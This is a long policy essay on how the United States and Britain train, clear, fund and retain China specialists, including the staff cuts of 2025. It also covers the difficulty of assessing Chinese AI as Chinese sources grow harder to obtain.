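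Judgements about intention are often conditional, such as how Beijing would respond if a government tightened controls on chip exports. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts at the institute still thought them weaker than top superforecasters. AI progress is also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so in September.

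Forecasts about a secret programme may be impossible to score because the outcome may never be revealed. Investigators did not learn what weapons Iraq had until after an invasion, and most estimates are never checked this way. Past cases are a poor substitute when testing AI, because a model's training data may include their outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that instructing a model to disregard what happened later does not reliably solve this.

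Average scores also treat a false alarm and a missed catastrophe as equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers point out that nobody would praise an analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict the Third World War.

The case for country specialists is therefore weakest for forecasts of public events within the next year, which are the easiest to test. For these, an agency has little reason to prefer one specialist's opinion to a trained team or a good AI system. However, the evidence supports employing people with some knowledge of the country over people with none. The Canadian results also show that regional specialists who have to defend their work can forecast accurately up to a year ahead. Long service plausibly helps, but the evidence for this is mainly a small difference among 15 people. No one has tested whether specialists are better at choosing questions, interpreting documents or judging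 a hidden programme.

An agency could test some of this fairly cheaply. It could give China specialists, trained generalists and AI systems the same new batch of Chinese tenders and policy documents, and ask each group what the programme will deliver and what further information the group would need. A year later, judges who did not know who wrote each answer could compare the answers with what the ministry had built, and check which group had asked about what turned out to matter.

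## The supply of American China specialists and the staff cuts of 2025

An American agency that wants to hire a China specialist depends on choices the candidate made years earlier. Training usually begins with a Chinese class at 18 or 19, followed by time in China, often a master's degree, and a long wait for a security clearance. The recruit then needs about eight years to become a senior analyst. People drop out at every stage. Far fewer Americans have studied in China since 2020. In 2025 the federal government cancelled grants for advanced language teaching and cut staff at several agencies that employ specialists.

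### How long Chinese takes

The U.S. Department of State teaches Chinese to its own diplomats and, in a list from January 2021, allowed 88 weeks, or 2,200 class hours, for Mandarin, twice as long as for Russian. According to Kubler, students spend the first year near Washington and the second at a school in Taiwan. The armed forces teach Mandarin in about the same number of hours but fewer weeks. Goodfellow Air Force Base's *Student becomes the teacher* (2022) gives the average Mandarin course at the Defense Language Institute in California as 64 weeks, or 2,240 hours. That is 35 hours of schoolwork a week, compared with the diplomats' 25.

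A university student who takes five hours of Chinese a week, 30 weeks a year, will have had 600 hours after four years, a little over a quarter of the State Department's figure. The rest has to come from summer schools and time abroad, or from an employer willing to pay someone to study for a year or more. Some recruits can skip much of this because they grew up speaking Chinese at home, but they are also more likely to have relatives in China, which can complicate a security clearance.

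The Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents American language teachers, found that enrolments in Chinese courses at American colleges fell by 13.1% between autumn 2013 and autumn 2016, compared with 9.2% for all languages other than English. Pinyin.info's *US postsecondary enrollments in Mandarin fall* (2018) argues that the true fall in Mandarin was larger.

The latest census listed on the MLA's *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English* is for autumn 2021. Inside Higher Ed reported that language enrolments had dropped by 16.6% in five years, about twice as fast as the number of students. Chinese enrolments fell again, though less steeply than Italian, according to Pinyin.info. Korean, which the State Department considers as hard as Chinese, grew by 38.3%, so difficulty alone does not explain the decline in Chinese. These totals are only a rough guide to the supply of specialists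 because a beginner counts the same as a doctoral student who reads Communist Party documents.

### Fewer Americans in China

The number of Americans studying in China has fallen much more. The annual figures in the table come from Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026), part of a long-running survey of American universities. The 2011/12 peak comes from The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026).

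| Academic year | Americans studying in China for credit |
|---|---|
| 2011/12 | nearly 15,000 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 |
| 2020/21 | 382 |
| 2021/22 | 211 |
| 2022/23 | 469 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 |

The pandemic caused the collapse, but numbers had already fallen by about a fifth before it, and the recovery has been weak. Americans still want to study abroad, including in East Asia. The Institute of International Education (IIE), which runs the survey, published its results for 2024/25 in November 2026. IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026) reports a 5% rise in Americans studying abroad and record numbers in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but gives no figure for China.

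The fullest account of the reasons is *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) by the US-China Education Trust (USCET), which promotes exchanges between the two countries. Its working group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, some of them in Beijing. The Chinese government creates some of the obstacles by refusing visas to certain scholars because of their subjects. It has also stopped foreigners from leaving in a few well-known cases, which has frightened students and their parents. But USCET found that incidents involving American students and scholars remain extremely rare, and that many Chinese academics still want to host them.

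Other obstacles arise in the United States. Many universities never reopened their programmes in China after the pandemic, or moved them to Taiwan. Rules meant to protect research in science and engineering also delay historians and political scientists. Several states have passed laws restricting dealings with China, which have led some public universities to cancel study trips and even ban orders of Chinese books and datasets. The bans on orders also harm people who study China from the United States.

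USCET warns of a "critical shortage" of specialists with experience of China within a decade, as today's specialists retire. USCET favours exchanges, and its warning is a judgement rather than a calculation. The 85% fall in student numbers since 2018/19 certainly exaggerates the loss of future analysts, because most of the 11,639 students that year never intended to become specialists. But the timing is plausible. Someone who would have gone to China as a student in 2021 might have joined an agency in 2024 or 2025 and had eight years' experience by 2032 or 2033. The agencies will not feel the full effect of the lost years until then.

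It is less certain how much an analyst of Chinese AI needs to have lived in China. RAND's translators learned a great deal about Soviet computers while working in California. A student can learn excellent Mandarin in Taipei, but will not learn there how officials in a mainland province talk about a target they cannot meet. USCET argues that China has become harder to understand from outside as censorship has tightened and official data have become less reliable, so time there is worth more than it was. But the same changes make that time less productive, since a student may find the archives shut and people unwilling to talk.

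The Straits Times' *Should young Americans study in China?* reports that Xi Jinping, on a state visit to Washington in 2026, invited 100,000 young Americans to visit China over the next five years, double the target he set in 2023. Chinese state media said the country had reached the earlier target ahead of schedule. But USCET found that the earlier visits were mainly introductory trips of one to three weeks for school and college students, and did not expect them to produce specialists in the short or medium term. A few visitors may start studying Chinese after they return, but they would still need about 2,000 hours of study to learn it.

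### Federal money for language and area studies

Congress began paying for this kind of training in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Title VI of the National Defense Education Act funded student fellowships and university centres that taught the languages, history and politics of particular regions. The programme later continued under the Higher Education Act. Its two main parts are now the National Resource Centers, which help universities keep teachers of less common languages, and the Foreign Language and Area Studies fellowships, which go to students. A related programme, Fulbright-Hays, pays for research and language study abroad.

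In 1991 Congress added the Boren awards, which fund students to study languages abroad. In return, recipients agree to work for the federal government for at least a year, normally in a job related to national security. This comes closest to training specialists for government jobs, although a year is short compared with the time it takes to become a specialist.

Students can't currently use much of this money in mainland China. USCET lists Boren and Fulbright fellowships, the Critical Language Scholarship and the National Security Language Initiative for Youth among the programmes that remain closed or suspended, at least for study there. The pandemic was one cause. Another was President Trump's decision in July 2020 to end Fulbright exchanges with mainland China and Hong Kong in response to Beijing's security law for Hong Kong. Some of the programmes continue elsewhere. The U.S. Department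 of State's *FY 2026 National Security Language Initiative for Youth (NSLI-Y)* invited bids in 2026 to run the youth programme.

The money for study at home nearly disappeared in 2025, as *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* (Magdó, 2026) describes. In the spring the Department of Education closed the office that ran Title VI and gave its work to four people who already had full-time duties. In September it cancelled all 228 current grants, sending every university the same letter. Eighty centres and programmes confirmed that they had appealed, and the department rejected the appeals with another standard letter.

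The department said it ended the grants because they were inconsistent with the administration's priorities and did not advance "American interests or values". It moved the combined $86 million to a one-time investment in historically Black colleges and universities, according to *Funding for International Education Terminated*, a notice from NAICU, an association of private universities. The letters contained no evidence that any centre had performed badly. A government may reasonably prefer to spend money on other students, but that does not show that the country needed fewer people who could read Chinese or Russian.

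Magdó, who works at a centre that depends on such grants, estimates that about 1,900 students lost fellowships worth more than $30 million. A March 2026 letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Beyer (2026), gives figures of over 1,500 fellowships and roughly 350 Title VI grants, not 228. The counting methods evidently differed. Neither source gives the number of students learning Chinese, and the fellowships covered more than 100 languages, so these totals cannot measure the loss of China specialists. Some universities also used their own money to support students who had expected fellowships.

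Congress restored most of the funding in January 2026, though the administration had requested none. It approved $70.4 million for Title VI, down from $75.4 million the year before, and $10.3 million for Fulbright-Hays, according to NAFSA, an association of international educators. It also required the department to employ enough staff to run the programmes.

In June the department announced a new grant competition with the State Department, set out in the U.S. Department of Education's *Centers Aligned with Areas for National Need (CAANN) Program* (2026). NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants* describes it as replacing the usual Title VI competition, with a separate $10 million programme replacing Fulbright-Hays. The Education Department expected to make about 50 awards to universities, averaging $1.4 million each, for projects lasting up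 to four years. The named languages included Mandarin, Russian, Spanish, Italian and many others. Choosing Chinese earned applicants no extra points, though they could earn them for using AI tools in the classroom or having a governor's endorsement.

The new programme would provide less money each year than its total suggests. Fifty awards of $1.4 million would use up the whole $70 million, which is $17.5 million a year over four years. Magdó puts the combined funding of the centres and fellowships before the cancellation at about $60 million. The difference would shrink if Congress kept approving similar sums and the department spent them on further awards, which the announcement allows for. The announcement mainly concerns teaching, research and links between universities and other organisations, so it is also unclear how much would reach students as fellowships. The government can fairly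 argue that it has tied the money more closely to national security, but a university can't easily keep a teacher of advanced Chinese without knowing from year to year whether the grant will continue.

### Security clearances

A graduate who has learned Chinese and lived in China still needs a security clearance to work as an intelligence analyst. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about where they have lived in the past ten years, their foreign travel and close foreign contacts in the past seven years, and their relatives, including any who are foreign citizens. Officials then judge the answers against the guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in June 2017.

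Under these guidelines, officials assess whether an applicant's relatives, friends, property or business in China could give someone a hold over the applicant. Having lived there does not in itself disqualify anyone. Officials must also consider which country is involved and whether its government is known to seek American secrets. Applicants can answer the concern by showing, for example, that a contact is casual and infrequent, or that their ties to the United States are much stronger. If doubt remains, officials must refuse the clearance.

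Suppose two applicants have each spent two years in Chengdu. One now hears only from a former teacher there, who sends a message each new year. The other married someone from the city and speaks to the spouse's parents every week. The first has a relatively simple case for a security clearance. The second may be just as loyal and may understand China better, but the Chinese authorities could threaten the parents. Even the first may wait a long time, because an American investigator can interview a neighbour in Ohio far more easily than a landlord in Chengdu.

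USCET, which wants more Americans to study in China, accepts that Chinese intelligence has approached students there and recruited a few. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, went back after graduating and answered an advertisement for a paid essay on US-China relations. This led him to Chinese intelligence officers, who paid him about $70,000 in all while he applied to the State Department and then the CIA. He hid these contacts on his CIA application. The CIA never hired him, and he pleaded guilty in 2010. Such cases are rare among the many thousands of Americans who have studied in China, but one spy inside an agency could do great damage.

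There is good evidence that the process discourages people, but not that it unfairly rejects them. USCET found that students widely believed time in China would keep them out of government careers, and agencies that need people with China experience told it they were struggling to recruit. Applicants worried about long waits as well as refusals. But Rosie Levine, USCET's executive director, told The PIE News that there was no "clear evidence" that experience in China reduces an applicant's chances. Students were avoiding the country "out of 'an abundance of caution'".

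A false belief can reduce the supply of recruits as much as a real rule, and it is harder to measure because people who never apply leave no record. The agencies could publish approval rates and waiting times for applicants who have lived in China, alongside those of similar applicants who have lived in, for example, Japan. If the figures were close, students would have less reason to stay away. If not, the agencies could check whether real risks or slow investigations explained the difference.

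More modestly, USCET asks for clearer guidance on which activities cause concern and for public statements that study in China does not disqualify anyone. It has support from Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China. At the launch of USCET's findings, he called deep American knowledge of China a national security imperative, according to USCET's *Event recap*. Students would probably find such assurances more convincing from the officials who decide on clearances. Those officials cannot promise too much in their guidance, though, because each decision depends on the person's particular contacts.

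### The staff cuts of 2025

While agencies were struggling to recruit people with experience of China, the government was cutting staff in several places where such people worked. The smallest was the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had spent half a century making long-term comparisons of American military power with that of other countries, first the Soviet Union and later China. On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to close the office and move its staff to other jobs, and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his own priorities. Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime critic, had complained that the office paid for outside research of doubtful value and produced too few of the assessments it existed to write.

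Those complaints were about how the office spent its money, and reforming it could resolve them. Closing it before opening a new one risks losing experienced staff, as in the earlier cases. A group that compares two countries over decades depends on people who remember why its judgments changed, and they may not come back.

In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut her office by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. Congress had created the office after the attacks of September 2001 to coordinate the intelligence agencies. Gabbard argued that it had become bloated and duplicated work done elsewhere. The plan also ended the group that wrote long-range forecasts of global trends, and folded centres for weapons proliferation and cyber threats into other parts of the office. Most of the government's China analysts work for other agencies,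 such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, so the plan need not greatly reduce China analysis, but it could make it harder to bring the agencies' differing judgements together.

The State Department's cuts were the largest in number. On 11 July it gave layoff notices to 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers in the United States. Including voluntary departures, the reduction came to nearly 3,000 people. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the department had become slow and overgrown, and that thematic offices had too much power compared with embassies and regional bureaus. His reorganisation moved some of the thematic offices' work into the regional bureaus. In principle, this favours country expertise over thematic expertise, and a China desk could gain influence even as the department shrank.

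The way the department chose whom to lay off may have worked against that aim. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, objected that it had selected officers by their current post, not by their skills or record. Diplomats rotate every few years, so an officer who spoke fluent Chinese and had served twice in Beijing could have lost their job because they were working on refugees in July 2025. The department could have lost China specialists this way even if it cut no China posts.

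None of the three announcements gave the number of departing staff who spoke Chinese or worked on China or AI, so the totals are of little use for judging how much expertise was lost. The effect also depends on seniority, since losing 15 veterans to early retirement harms an office immediately, while the harm from losing 15 recent recruits appears several years later.

New hiring is just as hard to interpret, because agency-wide totals, such as the CIA's for 2026, do not show how many of the new staff know China. Some of those who left the government will have gone to universities or private companies, where officials may still be able to consult them. To know what it has lost, each agency would have to count its China specialists by language level and years of experience, including those now working on something else.

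## Britain's loss and rebuilding of Russia and China specialists

The effects of losing country specialists are easier to see in Britain than in the United States, where the cuts of 2025 are too recent to show their full effect. Britain reduced its expertise on Russia after the Cold War and had to start rebuilding it when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. British governments have since tried to train more people who know China, but have published little about how many they have or what those people do.

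### The research group that closed in 2010

The Ministry of Defence used to employ a group of researchers who studied the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from open sources. The group's origins went back to 1972, according to its successor, the Conflict Studies Research Centre. The Defence Academy, the ministry's college for officers and officials, absorbed it into a larger research group, which closed in early 2010. Former members now sell their analysis privately. Conflict Studies Research Centre's *About us* lists two forecasts from the group's time at the Academy: that Dmitry Medvedev would succeed Vladimir Putin as president, and that Russia and Georgia would go to war in August 2008. These are impressive, but a business has an incentive to publicise its successes, and two correct forecasts are little evidence of the group's overall accuracy without a count of the wrong ones.

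By 2014 the Ministry of Defence had few people left to watch Russia. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Towards the next Defence and Security Review* (2014) quotes evidence from Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House. He said that Defence Intelligence, the ministry's intelligence arm, had two people studying Russian military policy and had just cut the extra staff helping them from three to one. He said it had also abolished its Ukraine desk officer's post two years before. When it needed someone to cover Ukraine, it borrowed its south Caucasus officer and hoped nothing would happen in the south Caucasus in the meantime.

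On 24 February 2014, four days before the committee's date for the start of the annexation, the foreign secretary, William Hague, told MPs that Russian military intervention was "manifestly not in the interests of Russia or Ukraine". This looks like mirror-imaging, since Russia's leaders evidently saw their interests differently, but it is a poor guide to what analysts had told Hague. He was describing a conversation with his Russian counterpart and may have wanted to reassure Parliament. Sir Hew Strachan, a military historian at Oxford, said afterwards that the annexation had been predictable, but nobody can know whether the closed group would have predicted it.

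The ministry denied that events had taken it by surprise. Peter Watkins, a senior official, saw no need to bring the group back, because the ministry could consult its own intelligence staff, academics and think tanks. The committee was unconvinced and asked for a new research centre, more defence attachés in eastern Europe and a "red team" to challenge accepted views from a Russian perspective.

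The government's reply, which the House of Commons Defence Committee published in October 2014, promised no new centre. The ministry had created one post for Russian strategic studies and added staff to Defence Intelligence, though the reply did not say how many. The Foreign Office had expanded its Russia and Ukraine teams, partly with temporary staff. Asked for a red team, the government cited its existing sources of advice, including research by master's students at the Defence Academy. Temporary staff can be enough for a crisis, but one person in a new post could not do the work of a group whose members had read the same sources for years and could correct each other.

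### Russia expertise after Crimea

A House of Lords committee also found that European governments had been "sleepwalking" into the Ukraine crisis, and blamed a loss of analytical capacity across the EU (The Moscow Times, *EU and Britain sleepwalked into Ukraine crisis, British lawmakers say*, 2015). It found the same weakness in the Foreign Office. When the Lords debated the findings, one peer quoted Sir Tony Brenton, a former ambassador to Moscow, who thought the loss of language skills had harmed British diplomacy. The peer also praised the Foreign Office's new language school (Parallel Parliament, *EU and Russia (EUC Report) Debate*, 2015).

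Two years later the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the Foreign Office's Russia expertise had "disintegrated" since the Cold War. Andrew Monaghan of Chatham House told the committee that the remaining expertise was mostly in civil society and democracy, because that was where the funding had gone (*FCO's Russian expertise has "disintegrated", MPs warn*, Civil Service World, 2017). He said very few people knew the Russian economy, fewer knew the armed forces, and he could count the real experts on the security system on one hand. A total for "Russia specialists" would have hidden these gaps. A total for China specialists could hide a similar gap if most of them work on trade and very few on computing.

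The Foreign and Commonwealth Office gave more favourable figures in reply to a 2017 information request. It said it had increased the number of Russian-speaking posts in Russia and other former Soviet countries by 30% since 2010, and had lengthened its shortest Russian course from 10 months to 14. It counted 163 employees with some Russian, from beginners to people at degree level.

Both accounts may be right. The new posts were for diplomats abroad, while the MPs were mainly worried about a shortage of people who could explain Russian decisions. They had heard that a Foreign Office team of six covered all the former Soviet countries except the Baltic states, and that the defence ministry had one analyst of Russian military capability, according to IBTimes UK's *British expertise on Russia has disintegrated since Cold War, MPs warn*. A diplomat who has studied Russian for 14 months can hold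 a conversation in Moscow but still know little about how the general staff plans a war.

Language skills, at least, have partly recovered. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Russia* (2025) lists almost 100 current passes in Russian at level C1 or above. C1 is the second-highest of six levels on a common European scale, and the Foreign Office treats it as the level a diplomat needs to work in the language.

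### Parliament's findings on China

The Intelligence and Security Committee (2023), a group of MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies, found in its July 2023 report on China that the agencies had earlier moved resources from state threats to terrorism. Policy departments now seemed to be responsible for the more open forms of Chinese influence, but the committee saw "no evidence" that they had the resources, expertise or knowledge to respond. It also warned that Chinese targeting of industry and technology could become an "existential threat to liberal democratic systems", according to Jersey Evening Post's *UK response to Chinese intelligence threat completely inadequate, says report* (2023). The committee was mainly concerned with protecting British technology rather than judging how good China's is, but both tasks need people who know which Chinese companies answer to the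 state.

The government accepted in September that it needed "further investment in capabilities". It cited a strategy paper from earlier in the year as evidence of progress, according to Civil Service World's *China ‘targeting current and former civil servants’, ministers admit* (2023). That paper had promised more money for a cross-government China programme and for Mandarin lessons, so ministers had announced much of their answer before the committee published its criticism. They could fairly say that the committee was behind events, since it had announced its inquiry in March 2019 and a commentary published by the LSE called the report out of date in some important respects by the time it appeared.

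After the change of government in 2024, the new foreign secretary, David Lammy, ordered an audit of relations with China. In June 2025 he announced the results in the UK government's *China audit*, which reported a "profound lack of knowledge" of China's culture, history and, most importantly, language. Lammy promised a China route through the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate programme, and a worldwide network of Foreign Office staff working on China. He said improving these skills would be a core focus of a £290 million fund, though the fund must also pay for reshaping the workforce and for new digital systems. Most of the audit remains secret.

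### Counting Mandarin speakers

The Foreign Office trains diplomats full time for "speaker slots", overseas posts that require the local language. It aims to bring them to C1 level before they leave. This takes about a year for most languages and about two for Chinese. They have to requalify five years after passing.

Figures on Mandarin obtained through information requests by Steerpike, a column in *The Spectator*, are hard to reconcile with those from ministers and officials. The official sources include a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025) and evidence from Sir Oliver Robbins, then the Foreign Office's top official, in Beyond the Vote's *Work of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025).

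| Date | Number | Who or what it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | Diplomats with C1 passes | Steerpike |
| About 2021 | 41 | Diplomats with C1 passes | Steerpike |
| After the 2024 election | 22 | Diplomats with C1 passes | Steerpike |
| March 2025 | 64 | Staff who had passed at C1 or C2 in five years | Parallel Parliament |
| July 2025 | about 70 | Staff at the most advanced level | Beyond the Vote |
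| November 2025 | almost 75 | Current passes at C1 or above | Parallel Parliament |

The difference between 22 and 64 is probably too large to be a real change, so the two figures probably cover different groups. Steerpike's may leave out people who passed at C2, the highest level, or staff who are not diplomats. The choice of figures matters politically because Lammy told MPs, in Parallel Parliament's *China Audit* (2025), that the previous government had cut the number of diplomats who understood China. Steerpike's figures support him, but his own department's figure of 64 is higher than the 2016 figure of 45.

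Even an accurate count of passes would be a weak measure of expertise. Each pass is valid for five years, so 75 current passes mean that about 15 people pass or requalify each year. The count includes someone who passed in 2021 and now works on Brazil, but not a fluent colleague whose pass expired last month. It also omits native speakers who never took the exam, as a minister pointed out in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025). She said the department held no central record of its staff's languages and that compiling one would cost too much.

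The number of British diplomats who use advanced Mandarin in their posts is therefore not public. In March 2025 an MP asked what proportion of those in China had reached C1, and the minister gave the total of 64 instead. An MP asked a similar question a year later, and the reply in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2026) referred back to the answer that there was no central record. The department must know which posts in China are speaker slots and who fills them, so it could count these few people without surveying everyone else.

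In July 2025 the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, Emily Thornberry, asked where the government's 1,000 Mandarin speakers would work, and neither Lammy nor Robbins corrected her. But the audit statement had said that over 1,000 civil servants had received training on China policy. Lammy explained in a follow-up letter, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Foreign Secretary following up on the oral evidence session* (2025), that they came from 35 departments and other public bodies. Only about 120 of them had studied Mandarin at any level, judging by the figure in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Foreign Secretary following up on the oral evidence session* (2026).

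### Ways to train and keep specialists

Short courses for many departments are the cheapest method. They can teach an official in the business department to recognise when a Chinese investment needs a specialist's attention, but not to do the specialist's job. The China programme paid for 100 new part-time places in 2022–23, according to the UK government's answer about Mandarin training on Parallel Parliament. At two hours a week for 40 weeks a year, a student would need more than 27 years to complete the 2,200 hours that the US State Department allows for Mandarin. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* argues that part-time language courses have often had little strategic benefit, and that MPs and businesses also need to know more about China.

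Full-time training works better but is wasteful if people use it only once. Suppose a diplomat learns Chinese for two years, spends three in Beijing and then moves to Latin America. The Foreign Office will have paid for eight months of training for each year of use. A second three-year posting to China would cut that to four months, not counting a refresher course. One six-year posting would have the same effect, although fewer families might accept it.

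A language allowance, which is extra pay for people who keep up a language, could make a second posting more attractive, depending on who gets it. If everyone with a current exam pass gets it, it will encourage a diplomat in Latin America to keep studying Chinese, but not to return to work on China. If only people in jobs that require the language get it, they will lose it when they return to London, where they might be most useful as analysts.

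Permanent research staff deal with this problem more directly. The Foreign Office has long employed research analysts, who generally stay with one region while diplomats move between postings. But the Defence Academy's group was also made up of long-serving specialists, and it disappeared when the larger unit around it closed. Spreading specialists across several departments would prevent a single closure from removing them all, though each would have fewer colleagues able to spot their mistakes.

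Outside scholars are the usual substitute, and the defence ministry relied on them in 2014 to justify not reopening its own centre, but this source of expertise is not secure. Cranfield University's *About us* describes a Russia research centre that worked for various government clients but warned that it might have to close unless it found a main sponsor. In Times Higher Education's *The procession of university language closures will trip up UK diplomacy*, a former Foreign Office official complains that universities are closing language degrees while the department does a dreadful job of teaching languages itself. If officials depend on universities for expertise, they have a direct interest in whether universities can afford to keep it.

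Giles told the Defence Committee that countries closer to Russia assign more clever people to understanding it, and he thought Britain could learn from those countries. By the same reasoning, Britain might learn about China from Japan or Taiwan, although their analysts would bring their own assumptions.

### Rotation, promotion and the next round of cuts

The Foreign Office still rotates its diplomats. In December 2025 Robbins told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that the department's large number of senior staff was partly a natural result of this "rotational model". Ambassadors come home at a senior grade and need senior jobs, but there may be none in London on the country they know best. An ambitious China specialist therefore has good reason to gain experience of other subjects early. Lammy gave specialists another reason to broaden their experience when he told the committee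 in July 2025 that the Foreign Office "cannot be solely about geographic expertise" and needed more people with business and economic skills.

A foreign secretary can reasonably want this, and a department run entirely by country specialists would have other weaknesses. But this creates a problem for the new China route. According to Parallel Parliament's *Mandarin Language* (2025), the route starts with the 2026 intake and will give "a small number" of recruits a structured series of China jobs and training, including Mandarin. By the eight-year measure used earlier, they will become experienced specialists in 2034. Before then, most will have finished the programme and will be competing for promotion with colleagues who have worked on five different subjects. They will keep working on China only if some of the senior jobs they want are also on China.

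The Foreign Office is also shrinking, and Robbins expected to cut its staff by 15% to 25% by 2029. If the cut applies to all of its roughly 17,000 people, between 2,550 and 4,250 will go. An even cut would reduce 75 advanced Mandarin speakers to between 56 and 64, but the department does not intend to cut evenly. It planned to let about 500 people leave voluntarily in 2025–26, and managers could refuse applicants whose skills it would need later. This is safer than the American State Department's method of choosing people by the post they held, but it assumes managers know their staff's skills, which is doubtful without a central record of their languages. Managers also had to decide before they knew the department's future structure, and Robbins could not say how many of the remaining staff would work on China.

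### Who assesses Chinese AI

Ministers have disclosed far less about officials' knowledge of Chinese AI than about their Mandarin. The audit statement mentions AI once, alongside electric vehicles and space travel, as a field in which China has been innovating. In July 2025 Lammy told MPs he found it "slightly bizarre" that GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, had intense AI capability while the Foreign Office had very little. He was explaining how technology might help the Foreign Office manage with fewer people, so he may have meant skill in using AI rather than knowledge of Chinese AI.

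Judging by their public roles, several organisations could contribute to an assessment. GCHQ can intercept foreign communications and has technical staff. Defence Intelligence follows foreign armed forces. The AI Security Institute, part of the science department, tests advanced models and can run Chinese open-weight ones. The Foreign Office leads on China strategy and, according to Lammy, had most of the government's China expertise at the time of the audit. The Joint Intelligence Organisation in the Cabinet Office drafts assessments for ministers from all these sources.

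Public evidence does not show who is responsible for the overall judgement of Chinese AI, or whether country and technical specialists write it together. Neither the audit statement nor Lammy's answers on China address these questions. A joint team may well exist in secret. If it does not, Britain could repeat the separation between weapons and country specialists that weakened American work on Iraq, with the added difficulty that its model testers and diplomats work for different ministers.

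Secrecy also makes the arrangements hard to check. In 2023 the Foreign Affairs Committee called for an unclassified China strategy (Markson, 2023, *Report criticises 'incoherent' cross-government approach to China*). It was still pressing for one in early 2026, citing the strategies that Australia and Canada had published. Lammy replied that the Intelligence and Security Committee could examine the secret material. That committee's last China inquiry took more than four years, and an inquiry into Chinese AI at the same pace would not report until 2031. The committee could get a useful answer much sooner by asking for the government's three most recent assessments of Chinese AI and checking whether a China specialist and a technical specialist had worked on each.

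## Reading Chinese sources as they become harder to obtain

China specialists work mainly from what Chinese officials, officers and engineers have published. Jonah Victor, a former senior China analyst at the US Defense Department, writes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) that secret sources are better for war plans and weapons, but that published material usually supplies the basic evidence about what China's leaders want. This material has become harder to get because the US government stopped sharing its translations with the public at the end of 2013, and the Chinese government has closed off much of what foreigners could once read in the original.

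### The end of public translations

During the Cold War, the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) monitored foreign radio, television and newspapers and translated them for the government. Like RAND's translators of Soviet computing literature, its staff also interpreted what they read. In 1987, for example, they used the Soviet press and scientific journals to describe Soviet plans for space missions up to the end of the century. The Federation of American Scientists later made this assessment public.

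From 1974 anyone could buy the translations. An internet version, World News Connection, began in 1995 and the old daily reports stopped a year later, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *World News Connection* (2024). In 2005 FBIS became the Open Source Center, which concentrated more on analysis for readers with security clearances. When the CIA announced that it would end public access, FAS (2013) quoted a 1999 letter from Gary Sick, who worked in the White House during the Iranian revolution. Sick wrote that he had often found the translations more helpful than the classified papers on his desk.

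The CIA cut off the public feed of translated news reports on 31 December 2013. Its spokesman said the feed was outdated and too expensive to update, and that people could now find foreign sources and machine translation online, according to FAS's *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* (2014). FAS had objected that supplying the public cost the agencies almost nothing extra, out of an open-source budget of about $384 million in 2012. The CIA was referring to the cost of modernising the feed, while FAS was referring to the cost of keeping it running. The public had also been getting much less than officials did, because the centre ignored copyright when supplying the government, but the service could, with some exceptions, sell the public only the work of publishers who had signed a royalty agreement.

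In 2016 the centre became the Open Source Enterprise, part of the CIA directorate that gave up open-source work in the reorganisation of June 2026. By 2020 people could read its material only on government-approved computers, a restriction Cheng complained about in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* (2020). Even some officials had trouble getting it. A bill introduced in November 2023 would have given Congress, the Treasury and the Commerce Department access to existing translations of Chinese speeches and procurement documents, according to Axios' *First look* (2023). The Commerce Department runs American controls on chip exports, so it has an obvious use for the procurement documents.

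### What China has stopped publishing

Victor interviewed specialists from government, universities, the press and business, mostly between January and April 2024. The article does not give the number of interviews, and Victor warns that it may not represent a consensus. Most of its firm figures come from other researchers, and the interviews are more useful for showing how specialists were coping. Most were worried but undaunted, and many insisted they could still find what they needed by other routes.

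Access to Chinese military sources has declined most. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Lyle Morris (2026) writes that researchers increasingly infer Chinese strategy from outdated textbooks. Morris is a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute who previously worked at RAND and the Defense Department.

| Source | Use in judging an AI programme | What changed | Reported by |
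|---|---|---|---|
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), an archive of thousands of journals | Research results and complaints about equipment | Foreign subscribers lost some or all access in 2023; some returned in 2024, but not to certain security journals | Victor |
| Wind, a database with company registration records | Who owns an AI company | China limited some foreign access | Victor |
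| Ministries' top-level policy documents | Official aims | Ministries published 88% of them in 2015 and 68% in 2022 | Victor |
| *China Military Science*, a leading journal | How senior military theorists think about AI | The publisher appears to have withdrawn it from public use | Morris |
| *Science of Campaigns*, a textbook | How the armed forces would fight | The available text dates from 2006, before military AI became a priority | Morris |

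The documents that Beijing withheld included its latest five-year plan for science and innovation. In February 2025 China's internet regulator also banned people from posting undisclosed information about weapons tests, exercises and the capabilities of military units. Morris sees early signs that the ban has discouraged people from sharing military news.

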